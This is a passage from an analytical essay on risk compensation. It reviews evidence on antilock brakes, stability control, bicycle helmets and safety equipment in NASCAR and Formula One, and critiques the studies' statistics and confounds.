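| Run-off-road crashes | +28% | +9% | +1% |
| All crashes | about 0% | −1% | −6% |

The later wet-road figures include snow and ice and mainly cover crashes for which the driver was at fault. The 9% rise in fatal run-off-road crashes (90% confidence interval 3 to 15%) and the 6% fall in all crashes (4 to 8%) are statistically significant. The 8% and 1% increases in the last column are not significant. Most of the nonfatal collisions in the second row involved animals.

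Antilock brakes therefore prevented many ordinary collisions but made little difference to the number of fatal crashes. If the expected gain was the 10 to 15% forecast in Germany, the 1% fall in fatal crashes would mean that at least 90% of the gain was offset, and the 6% fall in all crashes would mean that 40 to 60% was. These figures are very rough, because the forecast was for severe crashes in another country. This calculation also counts the whole shortfall as the result of changed behaviour, although part of it has a simpler cause.

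Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of the company's models before and after they gained antilock brakes. On wet roads, cars with the new brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle in front but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This could happen without any change in how the antilock drivers behaved, because a car that stops faster gives the driver behind less room. Researchers who estimated the offset by assuming that every avoided collision was a net gain would wrongly attribute the loss from these rear-end collisions to the antilock drivers' behavior.

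Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are harder to interpret here than in the seat-belt studies, because better brakes should save some of these people directly. The falls of 27% and 13% suggest that drivers did not compensate enough to cancel that benefit. But the early fall was about as large on dry roads as on wet ones, and the later data showed no fall on wet, snowy or icy roads. Antilock brakes help most on slippery surfaces, so they should have produced larger falls there. Some other difference between the cars or their drivers may therefore explain part of the improvement.

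### Did drivers change too much or too little?

The increase in run-off-road crashes surprised NHTSA. Risk compensation would explain it if drivers took bends faster because they trusted the brakes, but drivers could also have crashed because they kept their old braking habits. People pump conventional brakes to stop the wheels from locking, and pumping defeats an antilock system. The pedal also vibrates and makes a noise when the system is working, and a startled driver may release it.

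Steering habits learned in cars without antilock brakes could also be dangerous. In those cars, when a driver brakes hard and wrenches the wheel, the front wheels lock and the car slides straight on. With antilock brakes, the car follows the steering and may leave the road. Such misuse wastes the benefit of antilock brakes because drivers have not adapted to them, whereas in risk compensation the adaptation itself wastes the benefit.

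*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) summarises the research programme that NHTSA set up to test these explanations. A national telephone survey found that many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had them. People often misunderstood the vibrating pedal. These findings support the misuse explanation, and it is hard to see how people could compensate for a system they did not know they had. But some owners said the brakes allowed them to follow other cars more closely.

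The steering explanation had less support. On a test track, experimenters suddenly moved a Styrofoam car into the path of drivers who thought the study was about normal driving. Some steered too sharply, but few left the road. Only 32% pressed the pedal hard enough to activate the antilock system on dry pavement, compared with 97% on wet pavement, where the brakes significantly reduced crashes. NHTSA also tested nine production cars for hardware faults and found no systematic weakness except the longer stops on gravel.

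Kahane and Dang think the early increase in run-off-road crashes may have been so large because drivers did not understand the brakes well. From 1995, NHTSA and the car industry ran a campaign telling drivers to keep their foot on the brake pedal, and the estimated increase in fatal run-off-road crashes is much smaller in the data from that year onwards. Newer cars showed about the same increase as older ones, so better hardware probably does not explain the drop. However, the campaign also told drivers not to follow more closely or corner faster because they had antilock brakes. If it worked, it could have reduced compensation as well as misuse.

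Kahane and Dang also describe research by Harless and Hoffer, who found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with antilock brakes were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers were in 11% fewer. The excess had disappeared by 1996 to 1998. Harless and Hoffer suggested that drinking drivers had been especially bad at using the brakes and later learned more about them. The increase was also greatest among drinking drivers who were young or had a record of dangerous driving. These are the people one might expect to drive faster because they have better brakes.

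In the later data, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads but by only 4% on dry ones, and the dry-road increase was not statistically significant. If antilock brakes had made people drive faster everywhere, crashes on dry roads should have risen more clearly. The pattern fits better with a problem that occurs while the antilock system is active. Kahane and Dang suggest that hard braking on a wet road uses up so much of a tyre's grip that even moderate steering can start a slide. But drivers who became overconfident only in bad weather would produce the same figures, and Kahane and Dang acknowledge that they have no convincing explanation.

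### Watching people drive with and without antilock brakes

An experiment by Smiley and Rochford gave the strongest support for compensation. As Mazzae and colleagues describe it, 80 people drove on a closed course, half of them with antilock brakes. The experimenters explained the benefits of the brakes to everyone who had them and let half of that group practise emergency stops. Those who had practised drove faster, on both wet and dry surfaces. But few car owners get a lesson like that, and on a closed course drivers risk little by trying out the brakes.

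In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speed of passing cars on public roads in Ohio with a laser gun and used their licence plates to identify those with antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes went slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not compensating. A small difference in the same direction at every site supports that conclusion only weakly, but the cars' age could explain some of the difference, because newer cars went faster and were more likely to have antilock brakes.

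The 2002 experiment compared the same drivers with and without antilock brakes. Twelve people commuted for two months in identical cars full of hidden sensors. The antilock system worked for one month and was disconnected for the other, and half of the drivers had it working first. The experimenters told the drivers which kind of brakes they had as part of a list of features, but not that the study was about brakes.

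Mazzae and colleagues found no significant difference in speed, headway, acceleration, steering or lane changes between driving with and without antilock brakes. When travelling at 55 mph or above, drivers averaged 65.1 mph with antilock brakes and 65.3 mph without. Average headway was 1.52 seconds with antilock brakes and 1.39 seconds without, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts, but sensor failures limited the headway data to only about half of the drivers.

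A very small increase in speed would have cancelled the benefit on dry roads. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if antilock brakes shorten stops by 5%, driving 2.6% faster restores the old stopping distance. At 65 mph, that is an increase of 1.7 mph. On wet roads, where the brakes shorten stops by 14%, it is about 5 mph. Mazzae and colleagues argued that their method was sensitive enough because it detected that younger drivers went about 3 mph faster than older ones, but that difference is nearly twice the one that matters on dry roads. The measured difference of 0.2 mph, in the opposite direction from what compensation predicts, still counts against compensation, but with only 12 drivers it does not rule out a small effect.

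The experiment gave the drivers little reason to change how they drove. The antilock system activated only 17 times, mostly because someone braked over a bump or rough road, and only once because of a near-collision. Eight drivers said their own cars already had antilock brakes, and they may have kept their usual habits during the month without them. Commuting on fast roads is also a poor test of whether people take wet bends faster. Munich's taxi drivers had far more opportunity to learn what the brakes could do, which may be why researchers saw signs of compensation there.

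### The Washington State drivers

Winston and colleagues studied accidents without observing how anyone drove. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records from 1992 to 1996. About half of the drivers had been in an accident. During the study, 270 drivers switched from a car without antilock brakes to one with them.

Antilock brakes had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Laboratory tests implied that the brakes should have reduced both, so Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had used the benefit to travel faster. But a safety device can also have no measurable effect because drivers misuse it, it works less well on real roads than in the laboratory, or the data are too sparse to reveal the benefit.

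The data on brakes were very sparse, and only 16 of the accidents involved a visible injury or worse. The estimated effect on collisions was 0.088, with a standard error of 0.271, in units that are hard to interpret directly. For someone who would otherwise have a 2% chance of a collision in a given year, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about two-thirds in that risk to a nearly fourfold increase. The 6% reduction that Kahane and Dang found lies well inside that range, as does a much larger one. The Washington data are therefore compatible with both a full offset and no offset.

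Neither NHTSA's driving experiment nor the Washington study found a significant effect of antilock brakes, but the researchers drew opposite conclusions. Mazzae and colleagues found no change in how people drove and inferred that drivers did not compensate, while Winston and colleagues found no change in accidents and inferred that drivers compensated fully. The driving experiment gives more direct evidence because it measured driving behaviour, but neither study was large enough to settle the question.

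The Washington study is more useful on who bought the cars. Winston and colleagues found that drivers with bad records were no more likely than others to choose antilock brakes, and that the buyers seemed on the whole to be safety-conscious. This is evidence against the worry that the crash record reflects reckless drivers who preferred the brakes. Safety-conscious buyers should have made antilock cars look safer than they were. The finding does not rule out other differences in the national data, since some models became sportier or more powerful at about the same time as they gained the brakes.

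To separate the effect of antilock brakes from the effect of who buys them, Winston and colleagues relied partly on whether someone had owned another car with the brakes. They assumed that earlier ownership affects the choice of car but has no direct effect on accidents. That assumption fails if the misuse explanation is right, because people who have already owned antilock brakes should be better at using them.

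Fred Mannering, who co-wrote the study, gave a personal example of compensation in Purdue News' *Study* (2006). He owned a newer car with many safety features and a 1969 sports car without antilock brakes. In the sports car, he made a special effort not to follow closely or accelerate hard on slippery roads. But a driver of a 1969 car has many reasons to be careful besides its brakes. Maheshri and Winston's 2026 critique of road-safety research sets out to explain the limitations of the main research approaches, including the use of data on individual drivers.

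### Electronic stability control

Mannering also expected drivers to offset the benefits of electronic stability control, which builds on antilock brakes and helps when a car begins to slide. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and if the two differ, it brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring the car back on course. Unlike antilock brakes, which work only when the driver brakes, stability control can act without any action from the driver.

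The early crash figures for stability control were much better than those for antilock brakes. Kahane and Dang report NHTSA estimates from 2007, which compare vehicles that had both systems with the same models that had only antilock brakes. Stability control reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and by 70% in pickup trucks, vans and sport utility vehicles. It reduced all fatal crashes by 14% and 28%, respectively. The federal government required stability control in all new passenger vehicles from September 2011.

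These reductions are strong evidence against a full offset, at least in the first years after people bought the cars, but they do not rule out a partial one. For instance, if stability control would have cut fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 50% with no change in driving behavior, the observed 36% reduction would mean that drivers had offset 28% of the benefit.

The crash figures do not measure what drivers noticed, so they cannot show that drivers compensated for antilock brakes because they noticed them, or that they did not compensate for stability control because it works unobtrusively. Antilock brakes were hardly conspicuous either, since nearly a fifth of drivers did not know whether they had them and the commuters in NHTSA's experiment rarely activated theirs.

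The misuse explanation predicts the same contrast. Antilock brakes help only if the driver presses firmly, keeps pressing when the pedal shakes and steers sensibly. Stability control requires none of this, so a driver who has never heard of it gets much the same protection as an expert. It also directly counters sideways slides, which antilock brakes often cannot stop. Stability control could therefore have prevented far more fatal crashes even if drivers compensated equally for both systems.

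A trial like Munich's could test whether it matters that drivers notice a safety feature, by giving every taxi stability control and telling only half the drivers. If the drivers who knew crashed more often, that would be evidence of compensation, since misuse could not easily explain the difference.

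## Bicycle helmets

Bicycle helmets, like seat belts, help only in a crash. Opponents of compulsory helmet laws often argue that wearing a helmet makes cyclists ride less carefully, which offsets the protection.

### The balloon experiment

Hedlund's first rule of risk compensation is that people do not compensate for a safety measure they don't know about. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet could affect people who did not think of it as safety equipment. They told 80 adults they were in an eye-tracking study and randomly assigned 39 to wear a fake eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap.

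Everyone then played 30 rounds of a computer game called the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Each button press pumps up a balloon and adds fictional money to the player's winnings for that round. The player can bank the money at any time but loses it if the balloon bursts, which happens at a random point between the first pump and the 128th. The risk-taking score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

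Helmet wearers averaged 40.4 pumps and cap wearers 31.1, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. A randomly chosen helmet wearer would outscore a randomly chosen cap wearer about two-thirds of the time. Helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for thrills and new experiences, averaging 23.2 out of 40 against 18.8 for cap wearers, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. The helmet had no measurable effect on anxiety, so it did not seem to increase risk-taking by making people calmer.

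Gamble and Walker suggested that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of protection, which made them more willing to take risks of any kind. Psychologists call this kind of influence priming. The effect would be broader than ordinary risk compensation, because a helmet can't make a computer game safer. Gamble and Walker offered the explanation tentatively and said it did not mean that helmets aren't useful. The University of Bath's press release, *Helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking*, suggested that the findings might even apply to decisions on the battlefield.

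The game is a poor model of dangerous cycling, because the people who took more risks were playing better. A player earns the most on average by aiming for 64 pumps, and both groups typically stopped well short of that. Someone who always aimed for 40 pumps would earn about 17% more than someone who always aimed for 31.

In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect* (2018), Radun and Lajunen pointed out that the experimenters knew which group was expected to take more risks. They fitted the headgear themselves and made a show of adjusting it, so they could have conveyed their expectations without meaning to. In some kinds of experiment, such expectations produce differences of one standard deviation. Gamble and Walker also did not report how they recruited their participants. If they were Bath students who knew about Walker's well-publicised helmet research, some may have guessed what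 the helmet was for. Radun and Lajunen accept that nobody can tell whether any of this affected the results.

The questionnaire result should make readers more suspicious. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) points out that psychologists generally regard sensation seeking as a stable trait, so putting on a helmet should hardly change it. Gamble and Walker measured it only once, when people were already wearing the headgear. The helmet group may have had more thrill-seekers from the start, which could also explain the balloon scores. Random assignment would produce a difference this large only about once in 500 experiments, but it is also hard to believe that a helmet changed how people described their own personalities.

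Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the finding with 40 people, a different game and real money. In each round, players chose between two gambles. One paid either 11 cents or nothing, and the other paid less variable amounts, such as 6 or 5 cents. Every gamble paid 5.5 cents on average, so they differed only in risk.

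Helmet wearers did not take more risks overall, and the two groups had almost the same sensation-seeking scores (22.5 with a helmet, 22.1 without). But helmet wearers chose the riskiest gamble about half the time regardless of the alternative, while the others avoided it when the alternative was safe. When the alternative was 6 or 5 cents, helmet wearers chose the riskiest gamble 49% of the time, compared with 26% for the others.

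Schmidt and colleagues also recorded weaker theta waves, a type of brain activity, at the front of the helmet wearers' heads. They think the helmet reduced cognitive control, meaning that people monitored their own choices less. However, the strength of a person's theta waves did not predict how often they took the risky gamble. The helmet group wore the helmet over a shower cap and an electrode cap, while the control group wore only the electrode cap, so discomfort could have distracted the helmet wearers from their choices.

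With only 20 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect on risk-taking as large as Gamble and Walker's, so it is weak evidence against their finding. It also provides little support for their finding, because they had not predicted the pattern that Schmidt and colleagues found.

### Did helmets make men ride faster?

Other researchers have measured how fast people cycle. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) examines an experiment in Bordeaux that Messiah and colleagues published in 2012. Messiah and colleagues randomly assigned 1,798 people who had borrowed bicycles for at least four months to receive a free helmet, a brochure promoting helmets, both or neither. They then excluded those who already used helmets. Cameras at five places in the city centre recorded 587 of the cyclists a total of 2,621 times.

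Men wearing helmets averaged 19.2 km/h, compared with 16.8 km/h for men without them. Women showed no such difference, and among men it disappeared at the sites where people rode fastest. Messiah and colleagues concluded that men compensate for wearing a helmet, but not enough to cancel its protection.

Radun and colleagues call this conclusion false. The researchers assigned free helmets at random, but they compared people by whether they wore one, which the cyclists chose for themselves. They also had no record of how fast anyone rode before the experiment. Perhaps men who already rode fast were more likely to want a helmet. Or the same man might ride slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid getting sweaty, and wear one for a long, fast ride at the weekend. In either case, helmeted men would be faster even if no man sped up because of his helmet. The result also rests on only about 60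 observations of men wearing helmets, 5.1% of all observations of men.

Messiah and colleagues could have kept the benefit of random assignment by comparing everyone who received a free helmet with everyone who did not. But so few people wore the helmets that this comparison would have been almost useless. Even if wearing a helmet made men ride 2.4 km/h faster, the average speeds of the two groups would have differed by less than 0.2 km/h.

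In a Norwegian experiment, cyclists who normally wore helmets rode downhill more slowly without them, while people who did not normally wear helmets rode at about the same speed either way. Radun and colleagues say it is another mistake to conclude from this that helmets make people bolder. The inference is an example of the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent. If helmets made people bolder, regular wearers would slow down without one, but they might also slow down for some other reason, such as feeling uneasy without something they are used to.

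We would still expect the Norwegian result if people gradually learn to ride faster in a helmet. Fyhri and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 31 people who did not routinely wear one. Each person rode 2.4 km downhill with and without a helmet, then practised riding in a helmet for up to two hours and repeated the test. After the practice, average speeds with and without a helmet differed by only 0.3 km/h (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.5). This is good evidence against a short-term effect as large as the difference in Bordeaux, but two hours may not be long enough to form a habit.

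### How the Bordeaux result spread

By April 2017, Radun and colleagues had found 20 publications that cited the Bordeaux study. Fifteen presented it as evidence of risk compensation, and only two were sceptical. One book chapter stated that men had sped up after new rules made helmets compulsory, although the study did not involve any such rules. A doctoral thesis wrongly described the cyclists as motorcyclists. Few of the passages that Radun and colleagues quote mention the study's conclusion that any compensation was too small to cancel the helmet's benefit.

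Some people repeated the finding even though it didn't suit their views. Pless, a strong critic of risk compensation, quoted its conclusion without challenging it. In an earlier report in Finnish, Radun and Lajunen had themselves cited it as evidence that men speed up in helmets. "Helmeted men rode faster" easily becomes "men ride faster when they wear a helmet", and a reader who has not checked the study's design will not notice the change in meaning. There were also few other studies to cite, as Radun and colleagues found only eleven articles on risk compensation and bicycle helmets when they searched a large database.

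### Careful people choose helmets

Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies published between 1994 and 2018. They judged that 18 did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from Walker's laboratory, and one was the balloon experiment. In ten studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists. For example, among cyclists in San Francisco who collided with motor vehicles, 37% of those with helmets were at fault, compared with 55% of those without. In Germany, cyclists in crashes were more than twice as likely to be drunk if they wore no helmet.

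These comparisons cannot show whether helmets change behaviour, because cautious people are more likely to choose them. In one of the ten studies, schoolchildren who did not wear helmets scored 31.5% higher than those who wore them on a scale that covered smoking, drinking, skipping school and bullying. A helmet is unlikely to stop a child from bullying, so the children who wore helmets were probably more careful or better behaved to begin with.

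Selection of this kind can completely hide risk compensation. Suppose cautious cyclists ride through 10% of red lights without a helmet and 15% with one, while careless cyclists ride through 40% without and 45% with. Suppose also that 80% of helmet wearers are cautious, but only 30% of other cyclists are. Helmet wearers then ride through 21% of red lights and the others through 31%. The helmet wearers look safer, even though every cyclist takes more risks in a helmet. Comparing companies that buy AI monitoring tools with those that do not could mislead in the same way, since cautious companies are more likely to buy the tools.

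Selection can also make people seem to compensate when they do not. Researchers in Germany recorded 3,416 trips by 76 cyclists and found that people rode faster on trips with a helmet. But those trips were also longer, and the difference in speed disappeared once the researchers adjusted for trip length and other factors. This fits the suggestion that people in Bordeaux put on helmets for longer, faster rides.

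Esmaeilikia and colleagues recognise that most of the studies did not measure changes in behaviour. Yet they argue that because helmet wearers ride more safely, helmets are probably more effective than crash studies suggest. That would follow only if wearing a helmet made people ride more safely. If careful people are just more likely to wear helmets, their lower crash rate is due to their caution rather than their helmets.

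The count of 18 unsupportive, three mixed and two supportive also depends on how one reads two of the Norwegian experiments, in which regular helmet wearers slowed down without their helmets. The Norwegian researchers took this as support for risk compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues classed both experiments as unsupportive. If they had accepted the researchers' interpretation, the count would have been 16, three and four.

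A count like this gives a survey as much weight as an experiment. Sixteen of the 23 studies used surveys or crash records, and only three measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet. All three were Norwegian and together involved only about 100 people. They provide no good evidence that new helmet wearers speed up, but they are too small to rule out a modest effect, and cyclists can also take risks in ways other than riding faster.

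A law requiring helmets reduces the selection problem. In New South Wales, Australia, a new law raised helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991, and the proportion who obeyed traffic rules rose slightly. Esmaeilikia and colleagues mention this result but do not count it because the report was not peer-reviewed. The result is evidence against a large increase in risk-taking among people who had not chosen to wear helmets. But some of the least careful cyclists may have stopped cycling when the law came in, which alone would have raised the proportion who obeyed traffic rules.

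### Do drivers give helmeted cyclists less room?

Helmets could also change the behaviour of people not wearing them. *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (Walker, 2007) cites research in which drivers tended to see helmeted cyclists as more sensible and predictable. These drivers might feel safe passing them more closely. This would be compensation by a third party, because the driver takes the extra risk and the cyclist bears most of it. Similarly, an auditor might check a company's payments less thoroughly after learning that a reliable AI system had approved them.

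Walker tested the idea by cycling 320 km around Salisbury and Bristol, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without. A hidden ultrasonic sensor on his bicycle measured how much room drivers left in 2,355 overtakes. Drivers passed significantly closer when he wore the helmet. A bus and a lorry each hit him, both times while he was wearing it. The collisions are weak evidence of an effect, because he wore the helmet for about half of the overtakes and so had about a one-in-four chance of wearing it in both collisions even if it made no difference.

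Olivier and Walter (2013) re-analysed the data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*. Vehicles passed an average of 8.5 cm closer when Walker wore a helmet. The difference was 5.8 cm after Olivier and Walter accounted for vehicle size, city and Walker's distance from the kerb. The table shows the unadjusted distances, calculated from their counts.

| Passing distance | With helmet | Without helmet |
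|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 45.6% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 39.6% | 42.1% |
| 2 m or more | 9.6% | 14.9% |

Olivier and Walter argued that only passes closer than one metre matter for safety, because one metre is a common legal or recommended minimum. After adjustment, the odds of such a pass were 13% higher with a helmet, but this increase was not statistically significant. Only 109 passes were that close, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% reduction in the odds to a 68% increase, so the data are compatible with no effect but also with a worrying increase. When Olivier and Walter defined a close pass as one under 1.5 metres, the increase in the odds was 21% and statistically significant.

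They also objected that Walker's sample was too large and so raised the risk of a false positive. This is a mistake, because a larger sample makes an estimate more precise without making false positives more likely at a given significance level. They are right, though, that a large sample can make a very small difference statistically significant, and that 5.8 cm may not matter when a driver has left more than a metre.

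Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that the one-metre limit was arbitrary and left Olivier and Walter with too little data to detect an effect. In their re-analysis, the whole distribution of passes moved closer by just over a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this could matter if near misses and collisions lie on a continuum, so that closer passes on average also mean more collisions. That is plausible, but Walker's study recorded far too few collisions to test it. Most of the shift in the table is from passes of over 1.5 metres to passes of 1 to 1.5 metres, and the data cannot show how much danger that adds.

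The two sides agree that drivers came slightly closer when Walker wore a helmet, but the helmet may not have been the reason. Walker was the only rider, and he knew both the hypothesis and when he was wearing the helmet. Radun and Lajunen suggest that he might have moved his head more without the helmet, as if about to turn, and that drivers might have given him more room as a result. They admit that this is speculation. A study could avoid the problem by using several riders who did not know what the researchers were testing.

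## Motor racing

Careful cyclists are more likely to wear helmets, which distorts most comparisons between people with and without them. Motor racing largely avoids this problem because the organisers make every driver use the same safety equipment. The National Association for Stock Car Auto Racing (NASCAR) runs the main American stock-car series. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel says he could compare the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, as their cars became safer. O'Roark and Wood (2004) add in *Safety at the Racetrack* that NASCAR drivers are all sober professionals and that races are postponed when it rains. Crashes happen in front of officials and cameras, and drivers who feel safer have a clear reason to go faster, because speed wins prizes.

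Safety rules also take effect on known dates, but often just after a death. The Los Angeles Times' *For Safety's Sake* reports that NASCAR required safer fuel tanks in 1965, the year after the driver Fireball Roberts died from burns. Injuries often fall after an unusually bad period even without a new rule, so a simple before-and-after comparison can exaggerate a rule's benefit.

### Accidents and injuries in NASCAR

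*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) argues that evidence of risk compensation had been hard to find because road accident data lump too many people together. It uses records of individual NASCAR races instead. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the data ran from 1972 to 1993, and a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, though total injuries still fell.

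Sobel and Nesbit looked at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that they too had more accidents as cars became safer. An influx of reckless newcomers therefore can't explain the whole result. But the five drivers also got older over those years, which could have affected how often they crashed.

We can turn their estimate into an offset by treating total injuries as the number of accidents times the injuries per accident, as with seat-belt deaths. Suppose a 10% improvement in safety means 10% fewer injuries per accident, and 2% more reckless driving means 2% more accidents. Total injuries then fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their old level, a reduction of 8.2% instead of 10%, so the offset is 18%.

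More generally, if a device cuts injuries per accident by a fraction *s* and accidents rise by a fraction *r*, the offset is *r*(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. The same rise in accidents therefore cancels a smaller share of the benefit when the device protects drivers better. The middle row of the table uses the highest estimate from Andrew Maness's *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014), a study of 662 NASCAR races between 1994 and 2013. The last row shows a hypothetical device that prevents 90% of injuries.

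| | Injuries per accident | Accidents | Total injuries | Offset | Rise in accidents needed for a full offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel and Nesbit | −10% | +2% | −8.2% | 18% | 11% |
| Maness, highest estimate | −10% | +3.8% | −6.6% | 34% | 11% |
| Invented device | −90% | +50% | −85% | 6% | 900% |

The hypothetical device would lead to 50% more crashes but far fewer injuries to drivers. Anyone who counted only crashes would think the device had failed.

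### The head-and-neck restraint

A real device may have come close to this. In a sudden stop, a racing driver's belts hold the body while the head keeps moving, which can fracture the base of the skull. A head-and-neck restraint makes the head and body move together. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* reports that three drivers in its top three series died from such fractures in 2000. A fourth, the seven-time champion Dale Earnhardt, died from one in February 2001, and NASCAR made the restraints compulsory that October.

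Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated the new rule as a natural experiment and compared data from individual races. Ross (2009) explains in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* that, unlike Sobel and Nesbit's, their data include this one large, sudden improvement. Econlib quotes their conclusion that the restraint almost completely eliminated serious driver injury while accidents per race increased. They also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint does not protect, just as Peltzman described risk shifting to pedestrians.

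The improvement was more gradual than the date of the rule suggests. The Washington Times (2001) reported that 42 of the 43 drivers in the top series already wore a restraint regularly when NASCAR made it compulsory. Some had resisted because they thought it might make them less safe, and Jeff Gordon, who was leading the championship, said he had needed time to get comfortable with it. Drivers who distrusted the restraint had little reason to take more risks because of it, so any compensation should have grown as they came to trust it.

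Teams also improved seats, headrests and belts right after Earnhardt's death. Tracks began covering concrete walls with energy-absorbing barriers in 2002, and all the oval tracks had them by 2005. The restraint may have done the most to prevent skull fractures, but a comparison of seasons before and after 2001 can't show that it caused the whole fall in injuries.

The fall in deaths was too large to be luck. Twenty-seven drivers in NASCAR's top series died from track accidents between 1948 and 1997, about one every two years. In the 20 years after Earnhardt's death, nobody died in any of the top three series. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that five years after he died, accidents were more common than before, but none of about 3,000 crashes in that time had killed anyone.

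Maness estimates that the restraints, the softer walls and a safer car design introduced in 2007 together increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6%, which suggests that the behavioural response was small. That increase would offset very little of the gain from equipment that prevents most serious injuries.

### Formula One

The evidence for a full offset in racing comes from Formula One, the leading international single-seater series. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

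Potter found a stronger response among drivers when looking only at changes in the chance of dying in an accident. The Oslo taxi drivers showed the opposite pattern. Those with antilock brakes followed more closely, but those with airbags did not. Perhaps racing drivers crash often enough to care a great deal about how well the car protects them, while a taxi driver may go years without needing an airbag.

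*Safety Improvements in F1 since 1963*, a study by the FIA, Formula One's governing body, gives counts for Potter's period and the decades after it. The rates below come from those counts, which exclude practice sessions.

| Period | Accidents per race | Driver deaths per 100 accidents | Driver deaths per 100 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1967 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 1968–1972 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
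| 1973–1977 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 1978–1982 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 1983–1987 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1988–1992 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1993–1997 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1998–2001 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

The figures up to 1977 look like a full offset, because accidents became much less deadly but so much more frequent that the death rate per race hardly changed. However, these rates are based on only 12 deaths in 15 years, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in deaths per race between the first and third periods runs from a fall of about 80% to a sevenfold increase. Potter's statistical model could use more information than these totals, but it was still limited by the small number of deaths.

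Cars also became much faster, which the FIA attributes to advances in technology and aerodynamics. Teams would have wanted that speed even if fuel tanks and harnesses had stayed the same. So some of the extra accidents probably had nothing to do with drivers feeling safer.

The apparent offset did not last, whatever its cause. From 1983 to 1992, no driver died in any of Formula One's 159 races. At the 1963–1977 rate, about ten would have died. Accidents per race over those ten years averaged more than twice the 1968–1972 rate, so drivers had not returned to their old caution. One explanation is that safety engineering kept improving while drivers were willing to have only so many more accidents, since a driver who crashes usually loses the race, however safe the car is. This is simpler than the reply Wilde could make, that drivers had come to accept less risk.

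### Did something else cause the extra accidents?

NASCAR racing has shown that accidents can increase without drivers feeling safer. After a car nearly flew into the crowd at the Talladega track in 1987, NASCAR required restrictor plates, which limit the air reaching the engine, at its two fastest tracks. Qualifying speeds fell from as high as 213 mph to an average of just under 187 mph in 2000 and 2001. Many drivers thought the plates made racing more dangerous for them. With less power to pull away, cars tend to run in tight packs, where one mistake can wreck many of them.

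O'Roark and Wood found that races with restrictor plates had more wrecked cars but no systematic increase in driver injuries. We would expect the same pattern from risk compensation in safer cars, but these drivers had no new sense of safety to respond to. The plates arrived in 1988, during the years that Sobel and Nesbit studied, so an analysis has to separate their effect from that of safer cars.

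Later rule changes create the same problem for studies of the years after 2001. In 2003, NASCAR stopped drivers from racing back to the line after a caution, which should have prevented some crashes. But it also began giving a lap back to the first driver one lap down, which could keep more cars in contention. Building Speed argues that the play-off format NASCAR introduced later encouraged riskier driving. According to ABC News' *The New NASCAR* (2010), officials changed the rules for 2010 to make races more exciting.

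Better reporting could also raise the accident count and lower the number of injuries per accident, if officials started recording minor collisions they used to ignore. The FIA study does not define an accident, so this may explain part of the increase in Formula One. It is less likely to explain the increase in wrecked cars in NASCAR, since officials would have noticed those anyway, and it can't explain the fall in deaths.

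Differences in skill are another possible cause. In *Unraveling the Peltzman Effect*, Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2023) analysed data from the online racing simulator iRacing and found a Peltzman effect only when they left out a measure of each driver's skill. However, they were looking for an effect strong enough to make safety measures counterproductive, and drivers in a simulator do not risk their lives. Their result is a good reason to account for skill, but it does not contradict a partial offset among NASCAR drivers.

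The NASCAR studies therefore support a modest response more strongly than they support any particular percentage. They used different periods and kinds of data but found effects in the same direction. None of them suggests that drivers lost the whole benefit.

### Why rivalry could increase the offset

A driver alone on a motorway can keep all the added safety of a better car by not driving faster, and lose only a little time. A racing driver who does the same may lose to a rival who uses the added safety to go faster.

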